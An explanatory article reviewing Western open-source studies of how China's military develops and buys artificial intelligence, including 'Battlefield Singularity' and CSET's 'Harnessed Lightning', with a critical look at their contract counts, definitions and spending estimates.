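# Western studies of how China's military buys AI: "Battlefield Singularity", "Harnessed Lightning" and their successors

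## How the Chinese military buys equipment, and what outsiders can see

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) comprises all of China's armed forces, including the navy and air force. It answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs. Since 2017, researchers at two Washington institutions, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), have used open Chinese-language sources to study how the PLA develops and buys artificial intelligence (AI). CNAS's *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) drew on military articles, government plans, technical papers and press reports. CSET later turned to procurement records. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) selected 343 AI-related contracts from a single year's notices, and *China's Military AI Wish List*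 (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals, in which military buyers describe what they want. How much such records can prove depends on who writes them and what the military withholds.

"Intelligentization", the PLA's word for modernization built on AI, recurs in all this work. The term first appeared in an official defence white paper in 2015, according to Fedasiuk and colleagues. Intelligentization follows two earlier phases, mechanization (tanks, armoured carriers, modern platforms) and informatization (networks, sensors, precision weapons). The phases overlap a good deal, since some units already fly drones over data links while others are still replacing towed guns with self-propelled ones.

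"Military-civil fusion" is the policy of using civilian firms, universities and technology in defence work, and of releasing defence technology for civilian use. An earlier version made little progress under Hu Jintao, Xi Jinping's predecessor. According to Cheung (2019), in *Keeping Up with the Jundui*, Xi made it a national priority in 2015 and became chair of a new commission for it in 2017. Defence work has opened to civilian firms less than the rhetoric suggests. Liao and Arostegui (2026), in *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People’s Liberation Army’s Procurement Bottlenecks?*, estimate that only about 2,000 civilian firms had approval to supply the military in 2019, and blame licensing, secrecy rules and weak protection of intellectual property.

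### The reforms of 2015 and 2016

Until the end of 2015, four "general departments" ran the PLA under the CMC. One of them, the General Armament Department, oversaw weapons development for the whole military and also handled the ground forces' equipment, which in Cheung's view biased it toward the army. Xi broke up these departments. Joint theatre commands took over most operations, and the services (army, navy, air force and so on) continued to organize, train and equip their forces.

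The Equipment Development Department (EDD), which succeeded the General Armament Department, began work in January 2016 directly under the CMC. Its mandate is "centralized unified management" of the armament system, but it has less power than its predecessor in one respect. Curriden (2023) told a US congressional commission in *The Chinese Acquisition Process* that direct oversight of many acquisition programmes went to the services, while the EDD kept the planning. The EDD draws up a Weapons Equipment Development Strategy, which sets out assumptions about future wars and technologies. Ten-year, five-year and one-year plans turn this strategy into programmes and requirements. The EDD also sets military-wide standards and the rules for testing. It and a civilian agency, the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, license firms to do defence work.

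The CMC Science and Technology Commission, formerly a committee inside the General Armament Department, now reports directly to the CMC and focuses on longer-term work. *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation* (Kania, 2018) describes its ambition to be a "DARPA with Chinese characteristics", after the Pentagon agency that funds risky research. Each service runs its programmes through its own equipment department. The navy's has bureaus for aircraft, ordnance, submarines and surface ships, according to *PLA Navy Equipment Department & Support Department*, and it posts representatives in the cities with the important factories and institutes.

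The military academies do research and buy equipment for it. The Academy of Military Sciences, the most senior academy on doctrine, absorbed six technical institutes in 2017 (Lee, *Overtaking on the Curve?*, 2023). Ten state-owned conglomerates, including China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), supply most of the weapons. They sell finished systems to the PLA and buy components, software and services from smaller suppliers.

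### From requirement to award

In August 2020 the Academy of Military Sciences awarded Hunan Gaozhi Technology a contract for "intelligent satellite simulation software". A purchase like this can leave several records. The buyer may first publish a requirement, describing a gap it wants to fill, or an inquiry to possible suppliers. It then issues a request for proposals or a bid solicitation and evaluates the proposals that companies submit. An award notice names the winner and sometimes the price. Most awards follow a competition, though the buyer may also go straight to a single supplier. Further notices record contracts that the buyer has modified or annulled.

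PLA units, academies and state-owned defence enterprises publish these notices themselves as buyers. Some buyers use a tendering agency as a go-between, and the agency is not always as independent as it looks. Liao and Arostegui describe one that marketed itself as a civilian contractor but was a subsidiary of CETC. It was acting as procurement agent for a military unit when it was implicated in a leak of classified information in 2024.

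The main official site for weapons is the Weapon and Equipment Procurement Information Network. It opened in January 2015 under the General Armament Department, with the stated purpose of helping private companies into the defence market (IBTimes UK, *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*), and the EDD later took it over. In August 2016 the EDD's procurement bureau and the armament departments of the army and navy used the site to publish research projects for the first time. They listed more than 800 projects with 3.7 billion yuan ($557 million) in funding (People's Daily Online, *China releases weaponry research project information*, 2016). By April 2017 the list had grown to over 2,000 projects worth about 6 billion yuan (Proto Thema, *China opens military contracts worth billions of yuan to private companies*, 2017). In 2018 the EDD also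 used the site to declassify information on 4,038 defence patents, in fields such as radar detection and satellite navigation, so that civilian firms could use them (Go Taikonauts, 2018).

The site exists to find bidders. The military has much less reason to advertise a contract there when it already knows who will do the work, so foreign readers are less likely to see those contracts.

### What the military keeps back

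Notices are graded public, confidential or secret. Those collected for *Harnessed Lightning*, which cover April to November 2020, roughly indicate what share falls into each grade.

| Kind of notice | Public | Confidential | Secret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 2,705 | 2,509 | 406 | 5,620 |
| Inquiry | 12,268 | 659 | 4 | 12,931 |
| Bid solicitation | 7,508 | 2,767 | 416 | 10,691 |
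| Award after bidding | 15,028 | 1,855 | 356 | 17,239 |
| Award to a single source | 3,545 | 272 | 30 | 3,847 |
| Changed or cancelled contracts, and all other kinds | 8,859 | 5,962 | 1,058 | 15,879 |
| All notices | 49,913 | 14,024 | 2,270 | 66,207 |

Three quarters of the notices are public. (The study's text gives their number as 49,493, which must be a misprint for 49,913, the only figure that fits the total.) A researcher can often learn the requesting unit, the intended user, the budget and the winner from a public notice, but little about the others beyond the fact that they exist. Nearly nine in ten award notices are public, compared with fewer than half of requirement notices. A plausible reason is that an adversary would learn more from a description of something the military lacks than from the name of a software vendor.

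Large weapons rarely appear in the public notices. Fedasiuk and colleagues think it likely that the PLA's major programmes "are classified or otherwise not captured" in their data, which is consistent with the absence of any public AI contract above about $3 million. Secrecy is the obvious explanation, but the structure of the industry also matters. For most major platforms, Curriden notes, the PLA has only one possible lead builder, so there is no competition to announce.

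A new aircraft or ship instead passes through five stages inside the system: a feasibility study, project design with prototypes, full engineering development, testing and approval of the final design, and batch production. This usually takes ten to fifteen years. The contracts have tended to be perfunctory, without clear technical obligations. They traditionally guaranteed the builder a 5 percent profit on top of its costs.

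Small procurement notices occasionally hint at large programmes. CCAS's *CHINA-PLA* describes a day on which the procurement site posted nine new needs and 53 announcements, one of them for a project to model a ship's nuclear power system. Chinese military enthusiasts concluded that a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier had reached the evaluation stage. They may have been right, but the notice showed only that a buyer wanted the power system modelled.

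The contract for a piece of AI software may be public even though outsiders never see the product. Researchers who study big weapons have the opposite difficulty. Warships and aircraft are easier to follow in open sources over time, so Curriden's testimony concentrates on them and warns that its conclusions might not hold for software or components.

An award notice also does not show whether the supplier delivered the product or whether it worked. Liao and Arostegui find that the authorities release almost no information on how suppliers carry out their contracts. The services' military representatives, who are stationed in the factories and institutes, check the work. This arrangement has a poor record. The institutions they inspected traditionally paid their salaries and often hired them after they retired. By 2022, roughly 80 percent of the representatives were contract civilians, which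 relieved a shortage of officers but brought in many people with little grasp of military procedure.

Xi signed two sets of equipment regulations in 2021 that were supposed to tighten this system. According to CCAS, the second restates the division of labour from the reforms, in which the CMC is in overall charge, the theatre commands concentrate on combat and the services concentrate on their own development. Very few details of it have emerged, as Janes observed at the time.

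### The Equipment Development Department in the Western studies

The EDD is more prominent in studies of plans than in studies that count contracts. Kania lists it among the agencies officially responsible for carrying out the national AI plan of July 2017, alongside the Science and Technology Commission and the office of the military-civil fusion commission. With the services' equipment departments, it was to lead in setting guidance, requirements and funding for weapons research and testing, and to control several funding sources that supported AI projects in the 2016–2020 planning period. *Battlefield Singularity* also lists the 61st Research Institute as a laboratory under the EDD, with patents in cognitive radio (radio that senses which frequencies are free and adapts). A year later, Kania found that the EDD was funding research on quantum radar and sensing through a fund for defence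 laboratories.

This is good evidence of what the EDD was meant to do but weaker evidence of what it achieved, because Kania was writing less than two years after the department opened and largely in the future tense. She thought it too early to say whether so many overlapping bodies would speed up Chinese work on AI or hinder one another. Cheung was more hopeful, because he thought the EDD, freed from the army's interests, had a better chance than its predecessor of managing armaments centrally. It also had a well-connected first director in Zhang Youxia, who rose to vice chairman of the CMC in 2017. But Cheung expected much to depend on the EDD's relations with the services' own equipment departments.

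Lee writes that equipment procurement in China's military "has remained a service responsibility", as it is in the United States. Lee also found no Chinese counterpart to the Pentagon's central office for AI. Lee comes closest to linking the EDD to AI policy by inferring that a former EDD head, by then one of the two CMC vice chairmen, probably knew the state of the technology.

*Harnessed Lightning* mentions the EDD once in its main text, as a product of the reforms, and does not list it among the top buyers of AI equipment. CASC ranked first by number of contracts, and the Strategic Support Force, the PLA's space, cyber and electronic warfare branch, ranked second.

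Given the division of labour, that absence is roughly what one would expect. If the EDD's strategy called for better undersea surveillance, the aim would go into a five-year plan, and the navy's equipment department would build a programme around it. A shipbuilding conglomerate would get the main contract, probably without any public notice. One of the conglomerate's institutes might then advertise for software to classify sonar signals, and a small company would win. The only public record would name the institute as the buyer and the company as the seller, though the money and the requirement began with the EDD. A count of equipment awards also leaves out research grants. A ranking of buyers therefore cannot measure the EDD's influence. It also cannot confirm that influence, because a public notice seldom shows which plan a purchase serves.

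The EDD does sometimes buy in its own name, as its 2016 research listings show, and its best-known purchase was from abroad. In September 2018 the US State Department sanctioned the EDD and its then director, Li Shangfu, after the EDD bought aircraft and missile equipment from the Russian arms exporter Rosoboronexport, according to WordDisk's *Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission*. Li later became defence minister, then was removed in the purges of 2023 and 2024, which also removed senior generals from the EDD and the Rocket Force and executives of state-owned enterprises. Liao and Arostegui read these cases as exposing corrupt networks across research, development and procurement. They caution that such campaigns also serve political ends, so a dismissal is uncertain evidence of what went wrong in any particular contract.

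In April 2024 the CMC also abolished the Strategic Support Force, created in the 2015–16 reforms, and split it into the Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force, each directly under the CMC. The second-largest buyer of 2020 therefore disappears partway through the later contract data. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* draws on 2,857 award notices from January 2023 to December 2024, before and after the change, so a drop in one buyer's purchases over those years may only reflect a change of name.

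## 2017 to 2021: what Chinese military writings said about AI and human control

Before anyone counted the PLA's AI contracts, Western researchers learned about its plans mainly from what Chinese officers, engineers and officials wrote and said. Kania published *Battlefield Singularity* on 28 November 2017, four months after China's government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. She used articles, plans, patents, the PLA's official dictionary and conversations with academics at its National Defense University. She called her analysis "necessarily somewhat speculative" and warned that when she wrote "the PLA" she was not implying that its leaders agreed with one another.

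### From catching up to competing

Since the 1990s the PLA had looked for "trump card" weapons to exploit weak points in American forces that it could not match directly. Kania thought AI had given it a larger aim, which was to overtake the United States. The PLA had been slow to adopt information technology and feared falling a generation behind again, but the United States had no decisive lead in AI and might never get one. A week later, in Foreign Affairs (2017), she wrote that the PLA was pursuing many of the same technologies that the US military had prioritized.

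Much of Kania's evidence came from civilian research. By 2014 Chinese researchers were publishing more on deep learning than Americans were. Chinese teams dominated ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, in 2016 and 2017, and a leading AI conference in 2017 accepted about as many papers from China as from the United States. The PLA had good research to draw on, but these figures are weak evidence that it could turn that research into weapons. Kania also cited LinkedIn data that suggested an American advantage in AI workers, with 850,000 people in AI jobs in the United States and 50,000 in China.

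Chinese military writings were largely enthusiastic about AI. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and the PLA held high-level seminars on the result. One Chinese commentary likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The CMC's Joint Staff Department also took the match as proof of AI's potential in command. The comparison is loose, because a Go player, unlike a commander, can see every piece and knows the rules will not change. Some Chinese writers, however, cautioned that AI was not "all powerful".

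Kania describes five areas of work, roughly in order of how soon she expected results.

| Area | An example from 2017 or earlier |
|---|---|
| Unmanned vehicles and missiles | CETC flew a swarm of 119 small drones in June 2017, up from 67 the previous November |
| Intelligence analysis | Researchers hoped to use deep learning to read satellite images faster |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | A CETC institute patented a way to detect network intrusions with neural networks |
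| War-gaming and training | An AI system called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat human teams 7–1 in a national final in September 2017 |
| Support for commanders | A team at the National University of Defense Technology finished a planning system by December 2015, and some units received it, at least for trials |

Some of these examples are stronger than others. CETC flew the drones, but the scene of a swarm hunting down and destroying a missile launcher was computer animation. Chinese media praised the planning system as an "external brain" for commanders, but Kania found little detail on what it did. She still saw the United States and China emphasizing different uses of AI. The Pentagon's best-known AI effort, Project Maven, was meant to sort through drone video, while PLA writers were more interested in war-gaming and high-level command.

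She expected the PLA to struggle with data because it had little on its own forces that it could use to train algorithms, even less on its opponents, and its services kept their data in separate systems. The PLA also lacked combat experience and well-trained people. Some officers hoped AI would make up for both, but many AI systems need more skilled operators.

Her advice to the United States was mostly about its own research. She criticised the Trump administration's proposal to cut National Science Foundation money for intelligent systems by 10 percent, to $175 million, and wanted more effort to educate and attract talent. She favoured tighter screening of Chinese investment but doubted that any controls could stop knowledge from spreading. She also asked the Pentagon to test AI systems more rigorously, study how they might cause a crisis to escalate, and support unofficial talks with China.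 She thought an outright ban on "killer robots" was probably unachievable.

### The battlefield "singularity"

The title "Battlefield Singularity" comes from an idea that Kania found among "certain PLA thinkers". The idea starts from what the American officer John Boyd called the OODA loop, a cycle in which each side in combat observes, makes sense of what it sees, decides and acts. A side that completes the cycle faster can act again before its enemy has responded to the last move.

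AI speeds up the early steps of the cycle, because software can combine data from many sensors faster than a staff of officers can. The human decision then becomes the slowest part. A commander who insists on approving every strike loses time to an enemy who does not, so both sides are under pressure to automate. If they keep doing so, the fighting eventually reaches the "singularity", the point at which it moves too fast for a human mind to follow.

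Military writers distinguish a human "in the loop", who approves each action, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. In the Chinese writings that Kania describes, commanders move from the first role to the second. They keep the final authority but take no part in most individual decisions. That authority may be of limited use, because a supervisor who cannot follow events will often not know when to step in.

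The argument about speed is stronger for some kinds of fighting than for others. Ships already use highly automated defences against incoming missiles because a crew may have only seconds to respond, but a commander planning a landing over several weeks isn't under that pressure. Speed also helps only if the decisions are good. Kania warned that automated systems on both sides could escalate a conflict that neither side wanted. In practice, she thought, both militaries had to decide how much autonomy each mission called for.

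The idea is weak evidence of Chinese policy. When Kania introduces it in her summary, she cites only one article, by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, which an official military website published in the month of AlphaGo's victory. She thought it unlikely that the PLA had reached any consensus on taking humans out of the loop, but she was struck that PLA writers discussed the possibility openly.

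She had several reasons to think the PLA might accept more autonomy than the US military would. Its leaders put limited trust in their own personnel, and an anti-corruption campaign was under way. Senior officers wanted to make command more "scientific"; one army commander, Li Qiaoming, hoped big data would help clear the "fog of war". PLA authors had written little about the legal and ethical problems. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, had predicted that authoritarian governments would drift towards full automation because they regard people as the weak point.

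But commanders who do not trust junior officers to make decisions may not trust software either. PLA commanders had used information technology to bypass several levels of command and direct small units themselves, a habit known as "skip-echelon command". The Party also has reasons to worry about machines it cannot predict. In 2017 Tencent shut down two chatbots after they called the Party corrupt and incompetent. General Liu Guozhi, who headed the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, considered a combination of human and machine the highest form of intelligence. Kania concluded that the PLA might be less averse than the United States to removing people from decisions but was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon. The PLA's command culture could lead it either to automate decisions or to keep people in control, so it is not enough to predict which will happen.

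For the American side she relied on official policy. A 2012 Pentagon directive required human judgment over the use of autonomous weapons, and Ashton Carter, a former defence secretary, had said that the US military would "never" pursue true autonomy. She doubted that this commitment would survive if rivals gained an advantage by dropping human control. She also asked whether a person is really in the loop when machine learning has already processed most of the intelligence behind the decision. Her comparison is uneven, though, because she set the stated policy of American officials beside the speculation of individual Chinese officers, and American officers speculate too.

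### Fears of escalation

Other researchers found that Chinese experts worried about the same dynamics. Gregory Allen, who wrote CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, heads of military AI research and company executives. One official told him that AI would "lower the threshold of military action", since a state risks fewer of its own people when it attacks with machines. Others feared that countries would misread each other's actions because no norms existed for such systems. Allen told Vincent (2019), a reporter for The Verge, that one official had described a specific case in which the use of a drone led to a conflict nobody intended.

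Some of these officials wanted international limits. A senior scholar at a PLA think tank supported something like arms control for military robots and for AI in cybersecurity, but thought it would be very hard to enforce because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is difficult to monitor.

On the same trips Allen heard a very different message from Zeng Yi, an executive at China's third-largest defence company, who told a forum in Beijing that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlefields and that lethal autonomous weapons would be common by 2025. Zeng's company stood to profit from that future, so his speech is better evidence of what the industry hoped to build than of what the PLA had decided to buy. Still, Allen judged that most of China's leadership saw greater military use of AI as inevitable and was pursuing it aggressively. He did not think this made their worries insincere,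 because states have often deplored arms races while taking part in them.

For CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), Ryan Fedasiuk, later first author of *Harnessed Lightning*, read 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. These writers expected AI to make it easier to find and strike targets. They also expected it to undermine strategic stability, most often because it could raise the risk of miscalculation or escalation and make it harder for a country to retaliate after an attack.

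Chinese authors feared several particular American systems, including the AGM-158C, a long-range anti-ship missile that uses AI, software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks, and software that helps commanders make decisions. They thought these systems could overwhelm Chinese air defences, expose command networks or leave China too little time to respond to an attack. Fedasiuk found that the Chinese authors tended to overestimate American capabilities, sometimes because they relied on old or inaccurate projections. He compared this to the American belief in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

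Allen's conversations and the Chinese articles Fedasiuk studied support each other to some extent. A diplomat has an obvious reason to tell an American visitor that China fears an arms race. An engineer writing for Chinese colleagues has less reason to say so, which makes it more likely that the worry is real. But Fedasiuk notes that the Chinese writers often used the gap with the United States to argue for more research and investment, which may have given them a reason to exaggerate it.

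### China's position on autonomous weapons

In December 2016 China submitted a paper to a United Nations conference that called for international law to regulate fully autonomous weapons. In April 2018 its delegation went further and said that it wanted to ban their use. It then defined them so narrowly that the ban would have covered almost nothing. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, lists the five characteristics in the Chinese definition:

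- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control during the entire task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- Its effects are indiscriminate, whatever the conditions or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops beyond what humans expect.

This definition would exclude a drone that picked its own targets but had an off switch, while the Pentagon's would include it because it covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ..." Kania points out that no military seems to want a weapon it cannot stop, and that an indiscriminate weapon would already violate the law of armed conflict.

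Allen called the definition "bizarrely narrow" and thought it let China get good publicity for supporting a ban while it kept developing the weapons. Kania saw it as "legal warfare", in which a state uses the law to constrain its opponents while avoiding constraints on itself. Both inferred a motive from the wording, with good reason. In October 2019 China again called for a binding treaty on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but when Kania wrote the following April, China had still not clarified what it meant. She added that the other major powers were also unwilling to accept serious limits.

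Her 2020 paper is more cautious than *Battlefield Singularity* about what the PLA could do. As early as 2011, the PLA's dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Kania found "no direct evidence" that the PLA had formally fielded anything that fully met this definition, though some of its systems came close. No one could judge with high confidence how mature the technology was, partly because an autonomous drone and a remotely controlled one can look alike.

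Sales material is also ambiguous. According to Allen, the Chinese company Ziyan sold the United Arab Emirates a 38-kilogram armed drone, the Blowfish A2, which it advertised as carrying out "targeted precision strikes" autonomously. That could mean the drone chooses whom to attack, or only that it flies itself to a target a person has chosen.

In 2017 Kania quoted a missile designer at the state-owned company CASIC as promising cruise missiles with a very high level of AI and "automation". Her 2020 paper quotes the same sentence with "autonomy" instead. An automated missile may only follow a fixed routine, whereas an autonomous one might choose between targets, so a reader of the second version could easily conclude that the designer had promised more.

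In 2017 she had asked whether the PLA would be willing to take people out of decisions, but by 2020 her main worry was that it might rush out unsafe or untested weapons. The PLA had published nothing about how it tested such systems, and she knew of no Chinese counterpart to the Pentagon's directive. But some Chinese military scientists had begun to discuss safety, law and ethics, a debate she had found little sign of three years earlier.

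### How far published writings can be trusted

Some of what Western researchers found in Chinese journals had originally come from the West. Allen observed that Chinese officials and their advisers read American think-tank reports closely, and government reports on AI often cite them. Kania thought the PLA had taken most of its ideas about combining humans and machines from American writings. *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (Dahm, 2020) describes Chinese military authors who believed their country was losing an AI race. They quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and cited an American commission on AI as evidence of US ambitions. The preface to *Battlefield Singularity* quotes the same remark to show Americans why they should worry about China.

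An American who finds a familiar idea in a PLA journal may therefore be reading a summary of American thinking. The article is still useful, since officers may adopt borrowed ideas, but it is poor evidence that China reached the same conclusion independently. Each side can also end up citing the other's alarm as proof of a threat.

*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), a study by the American research organization CNA, surveyed 52 articles that Party- and state-affiliated media had published between October 2017 and December 2020. The articles described a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy. But the PLA had not reached an official consensus on the basic attributes of AI, which it needed before it could write doctrine for using the technology. Kania had likewise found in 2020 that the CMC had not released any formal AI strategy.

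Deception is harder to rule out. Kania warned that the PLA might reveal some capabilities to send a signal and exaggerate or disguise others. Secrecy could also hide real progress, so the lack of evidence for a fielded AI weapon does not show that none existed. Articles about military AI are also mostly written by people who think the subject is important, since officers who consider it a distraction have less reason to write about it.

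Researchers have since used the method with larger samples or narrower questions. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 about the obstacles China faces, and RAND (2026) collected more than 100 from 16 journals with PLA affiliations. More articles give a better idea of which opinions are common among Chinese authors, but they cannot show which ones the CMC has turned into orders. Fedasiuk warned in 2020 that high-level plans are a poor guide to AI development in practice. The following year, he and two colleagues studied what the PLA was buying.

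## 2021: CSET counts the contracts in "Harnessed Lightning"

Fedasiuk and colleagues published *Harnessed Lightning* in October 2021. They reasoned that a military with a limited budget buys only what it thinks is useful, so contracts should be a better guide to its intentions than articles and speeches. They still needed articles, research papers and company advertisements to interpret the purchases, because the contract notices contain very little about how a product works or how the buyer will use it.

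### How they chose 343 contracts

"Harnessed Lightning" draws on 66,207 notices from April to November 2020. Of these, 21,086 announced contract awards, and 18,354 of the awards were public. (The paper's table of notices gives 18,573 public awards, an unexplained difference that is too small to matter much.) The public awards covered everything from toilet seats and ball bearings to complete combat drones.

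They searched the names of these contracts for 14 keywords, some specific, such as "artificial intelligence" and "computer vision", and others broad, such as "automatic", "unmanned", "robot" and "learning". The search produced 523 contracts, many of which had nothing to do with AI. "Learning", for example, also turned up contracts for military education. After reading the names and descriptions, they removed 180 contracts. The remaining 343 were 1.9 percent of the public awards, according to CSET's page for the report.

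"Harnessed Lightning" uses a broad definition of AI. It counts contracts for off-the-shelf drones, automatic weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution, but excludes those for drone moulds, wing parts and "intelligent welding systems". It acknowledges that the word "intelligent" in a contract's name does not show whether the product uses machine learning. One of its seven examples of electronic warfare purchases is for optical amplifiers and devices that switch automatically between fibre-optic lines, which few engineers would call AI.

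A search of names can also miss contracts, because a buyer may give an AI product a name that doesn't suggest AI. To check for this, the authors used Elicit, a research assistant the lab Ought built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They gave it the 523 labelled contracts as examples and ran it on 1,000 rows of the original data. It flagged a few more contracts, but none involved AI. This is only mildly reassuring, because Elicit was most likely to find contracts that resembled its examples, which all came from the keyword search.

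The authors also used Elicit to check how they had sorted the contracts by use. Its labels matched theirs in 50 percent of cases. One author then reviewed the mismatches and changed some labels, and on a second run 62 percent matched. The second figure is a weaker check because that author had already seen Elicit's labels. Where the labels still differed, the authors kept their own.

Agreement of 50 percent is better than it sounds, since a program that labelled every contract "vehicles" would have matched the authors' labels only 35 percent of the time. GPT-3 also made many mistakes. But the authors call their sorting subjective, and small differences between categories mean little.

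CSET later released the 343 notices, so other researchers can check how it labeled them, but not how it selected them, because the release leaves out the 180 rejected contracts and the thousands that matched no keyword. According to CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, the PLA had censored parts of some notices, and CSET removed passages that would have revealed where it got the notices.

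### What the PLA bought

The authors sorted 302 of the contracts into seven uses and labelled the other 41 "other".

| Use | Contracts | Share | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% | A drone swarm for the Ground Force, at $890,000 |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% | Software that processes text in several languages |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% | An "intelligent packaging system" for bullets, at $275,000 |
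| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% | A drone for reconnaissance and microwave jamming, at $160,000 |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% | A training centre for drone operators, at $630,000 |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% | A decision-making model for battalion and company commanders |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% | Deep-learning software that detects targets at sea |
| Other | 41 | 12% | Work on an "intelligent" accelerator card for computers |

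Vehicles, most of them aircraft, are by far the largest category of contracts. Yet "Harnessed Lightning" states in its conclusion that a "plurality" of the contracts relate to information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum. That category ranks fourth, with about a quarter as many contracts as vehicles.

"Harnessed Lightning" may misidentify one of the Strategic Support Force's most expensive purchases because of a translation error. It calls the $1.1 million purchase an "automatic high-altitude image detection system" and treats it as intelligence equipment. But the supplier makes weather radar, and the Chinese name of its matching product, which the paper gives in a note, refers to weather, not images.

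"Harnessed Lightning" also concludes that the PLA hopes to use AI to erode the American advantage in undersea warfare. Only five of the contracts were for autonomous underwater vehicles, and the report relies more on published research and sea trials, such as a 37-day test in which a Chinese underwater vehicle covered 1,250 miles of the South China Sea. The conclusion may be right, but the contracts provide little evidence for it.

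CASC and its subsidiaries were the largest buyer, with 82 contracts, followed by the Strategic Support Force (65), the Ground Force (58), the Navy (51) and the Academy of Military Sciences (34). The Air Force awarded only ten and the Rocket Force four. "Harnessed Lightning" infers that the Air Force was much less interested in AI than the Ground Force or the Navy, but the low count probably reflects how little the Air Force publishes. It published only 199 awards of any kind, against the Navy's 1,102, and AI made up 5.0 percent of its public contracts and 4.6 percent of the Navy's.

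The five services awarded 188 of the AI contracts, which made up 5 percent of their public contracts. For all other buyers, mainly state-owned defence enterprises and academies, AI contracts made up about 1 percent.

### Private suppliers and American technology

The notices named a supplier for 331 of the contracts. CSET counted 273 different suppliers, none of which won more than four contracts. It checked each supplier's website, job sites and Chinese financial databases to find out who owned it. CSET classed 166 of the suppliers, or 61 percent, as private companies. About a quarter of the suppliers were subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises, and most of the rest were universities. The private companies were generally small, with fewer than 50 employees and less than $1 million in registered capital.

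"Harnessed Lightning" found 108 private suppliers founded since 2010, which is two thirds of the private suppliers but only 40 percent of all suppliers. These figures do not support CSET's summary that most suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010.

"Harnessed Lightning" takes the number of private suppliers as a sign that military-civil fusion was working, contrary to the common view of a bloated state defence industry. Its evidence shows that small firms could sell AI products to the PLA, but not that they received most of the money, because a company with one small contract counts as much as a conglomerate. Public notices also favour newcomers because they exist to attract bidders.

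Only 22 of the 273 suppliers, or 8 percent, appeared on any of three American lists. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts sales of American technology to the firms on it, the Treasury's list bars Americans from investing in certain companies, and the Defense Department lists companies it links to the Chinese military. Unlisted suppliers still faced restrictions, because the United States normally refuses licences for sensitive goods going to a known military user in China. But a seller may not know that a small distributor works for the military.

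Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, which was on none of the lists, shows how this could happen. In August 2020 it won a contract to supply CASC with intelligent sensor equipment. A Chinese business directory describes it mainly as a distributor of American and Japanese instruments, but the study does not establish which sensors CASC received. Links to two American firms are clearer. The Navy's Submarine Academy bought ship-tracking data from a Chinese company that used Orbcomm's satellites, and the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital had invested in two of the PLA's AI suppliers.

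In the Politico Magazine article *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, Fedasiuk argued that adding companies to lists one at a time could not keep up. The Commerce Department had seven officers to review every application to sell to firms on the Entity List, and a company could escape a listing by changing its name. He suggested screening broad categories of technology instead. *Harnessed Lightning* warned that cutting off advanced chips altogether could help China's own chip industry grow.

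### The spending estimate

China does not publish what its military spends on AI, so Fedasiuk and colleagues worked it out from the defence budget. The official budget for 2021 was $209 billion. In 2017, the last year with detailed figures, 41 percent of the budget went on equipment, and the authors assumed that this share had not changed. They then multiplied equipment spending by AI's share of the public contracts:

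- $209 billion × 41% ≈ $86 billion for equipment
- $86 billion × 1.9% ≈ $1.6 billion for AI

CSET describes this as a floor and thinks it likely that the PLA spends more.

The contracts themselves come to far less than the $1.6 billion estimate. Only 205 gave a price, and these add up to $49 million, an average of about $240,000. (A note in the study gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, which is ten times too high. At the exchange rate used elsewhere in the study, it should be about 350 million.) If the unpriced contracts cost the same on average, all 343 would come to about $82 million over eight months, or $123 million a year. The estimate is 13 times that, so nearly all of the spending in it is assumed rather than observed.

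The estimate is based on the assumption that AI's share of the money equals its share of the contracts. If a military awarded 100 contracts, two for AI at $240,000 each and the rest averaging $1 million, AI would account for 2 percent of the contracts but only about half a percent of the money. The study does not give the total value of the 18,354 public awards, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

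"Harnessed Lightning" argues that true spending is probably higher than its estimate. AI is a new technology, so much of the money goes to research, which a count of equipment purchases misses, and the most expensive AI projects are probably secret. Both points are reasonable, but the most expensive ships and missiles are missing from the notices too, and nobody outside the PLA knows whether AI takes more or less than 1.9 percent of the secret budget. The $1.6 billion figure is therefore a rough guess that could be too high.

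The estimate also depends heavily on which buyers one counts. The five services buy the equipment that troops use, while many of the conglomerates' contracts are for parts and supplies, so one could argue for using the services' share of 5 percent. That would put AI spending at about $4.3 billion, though this figure has the same weaknesses as the first estimate.

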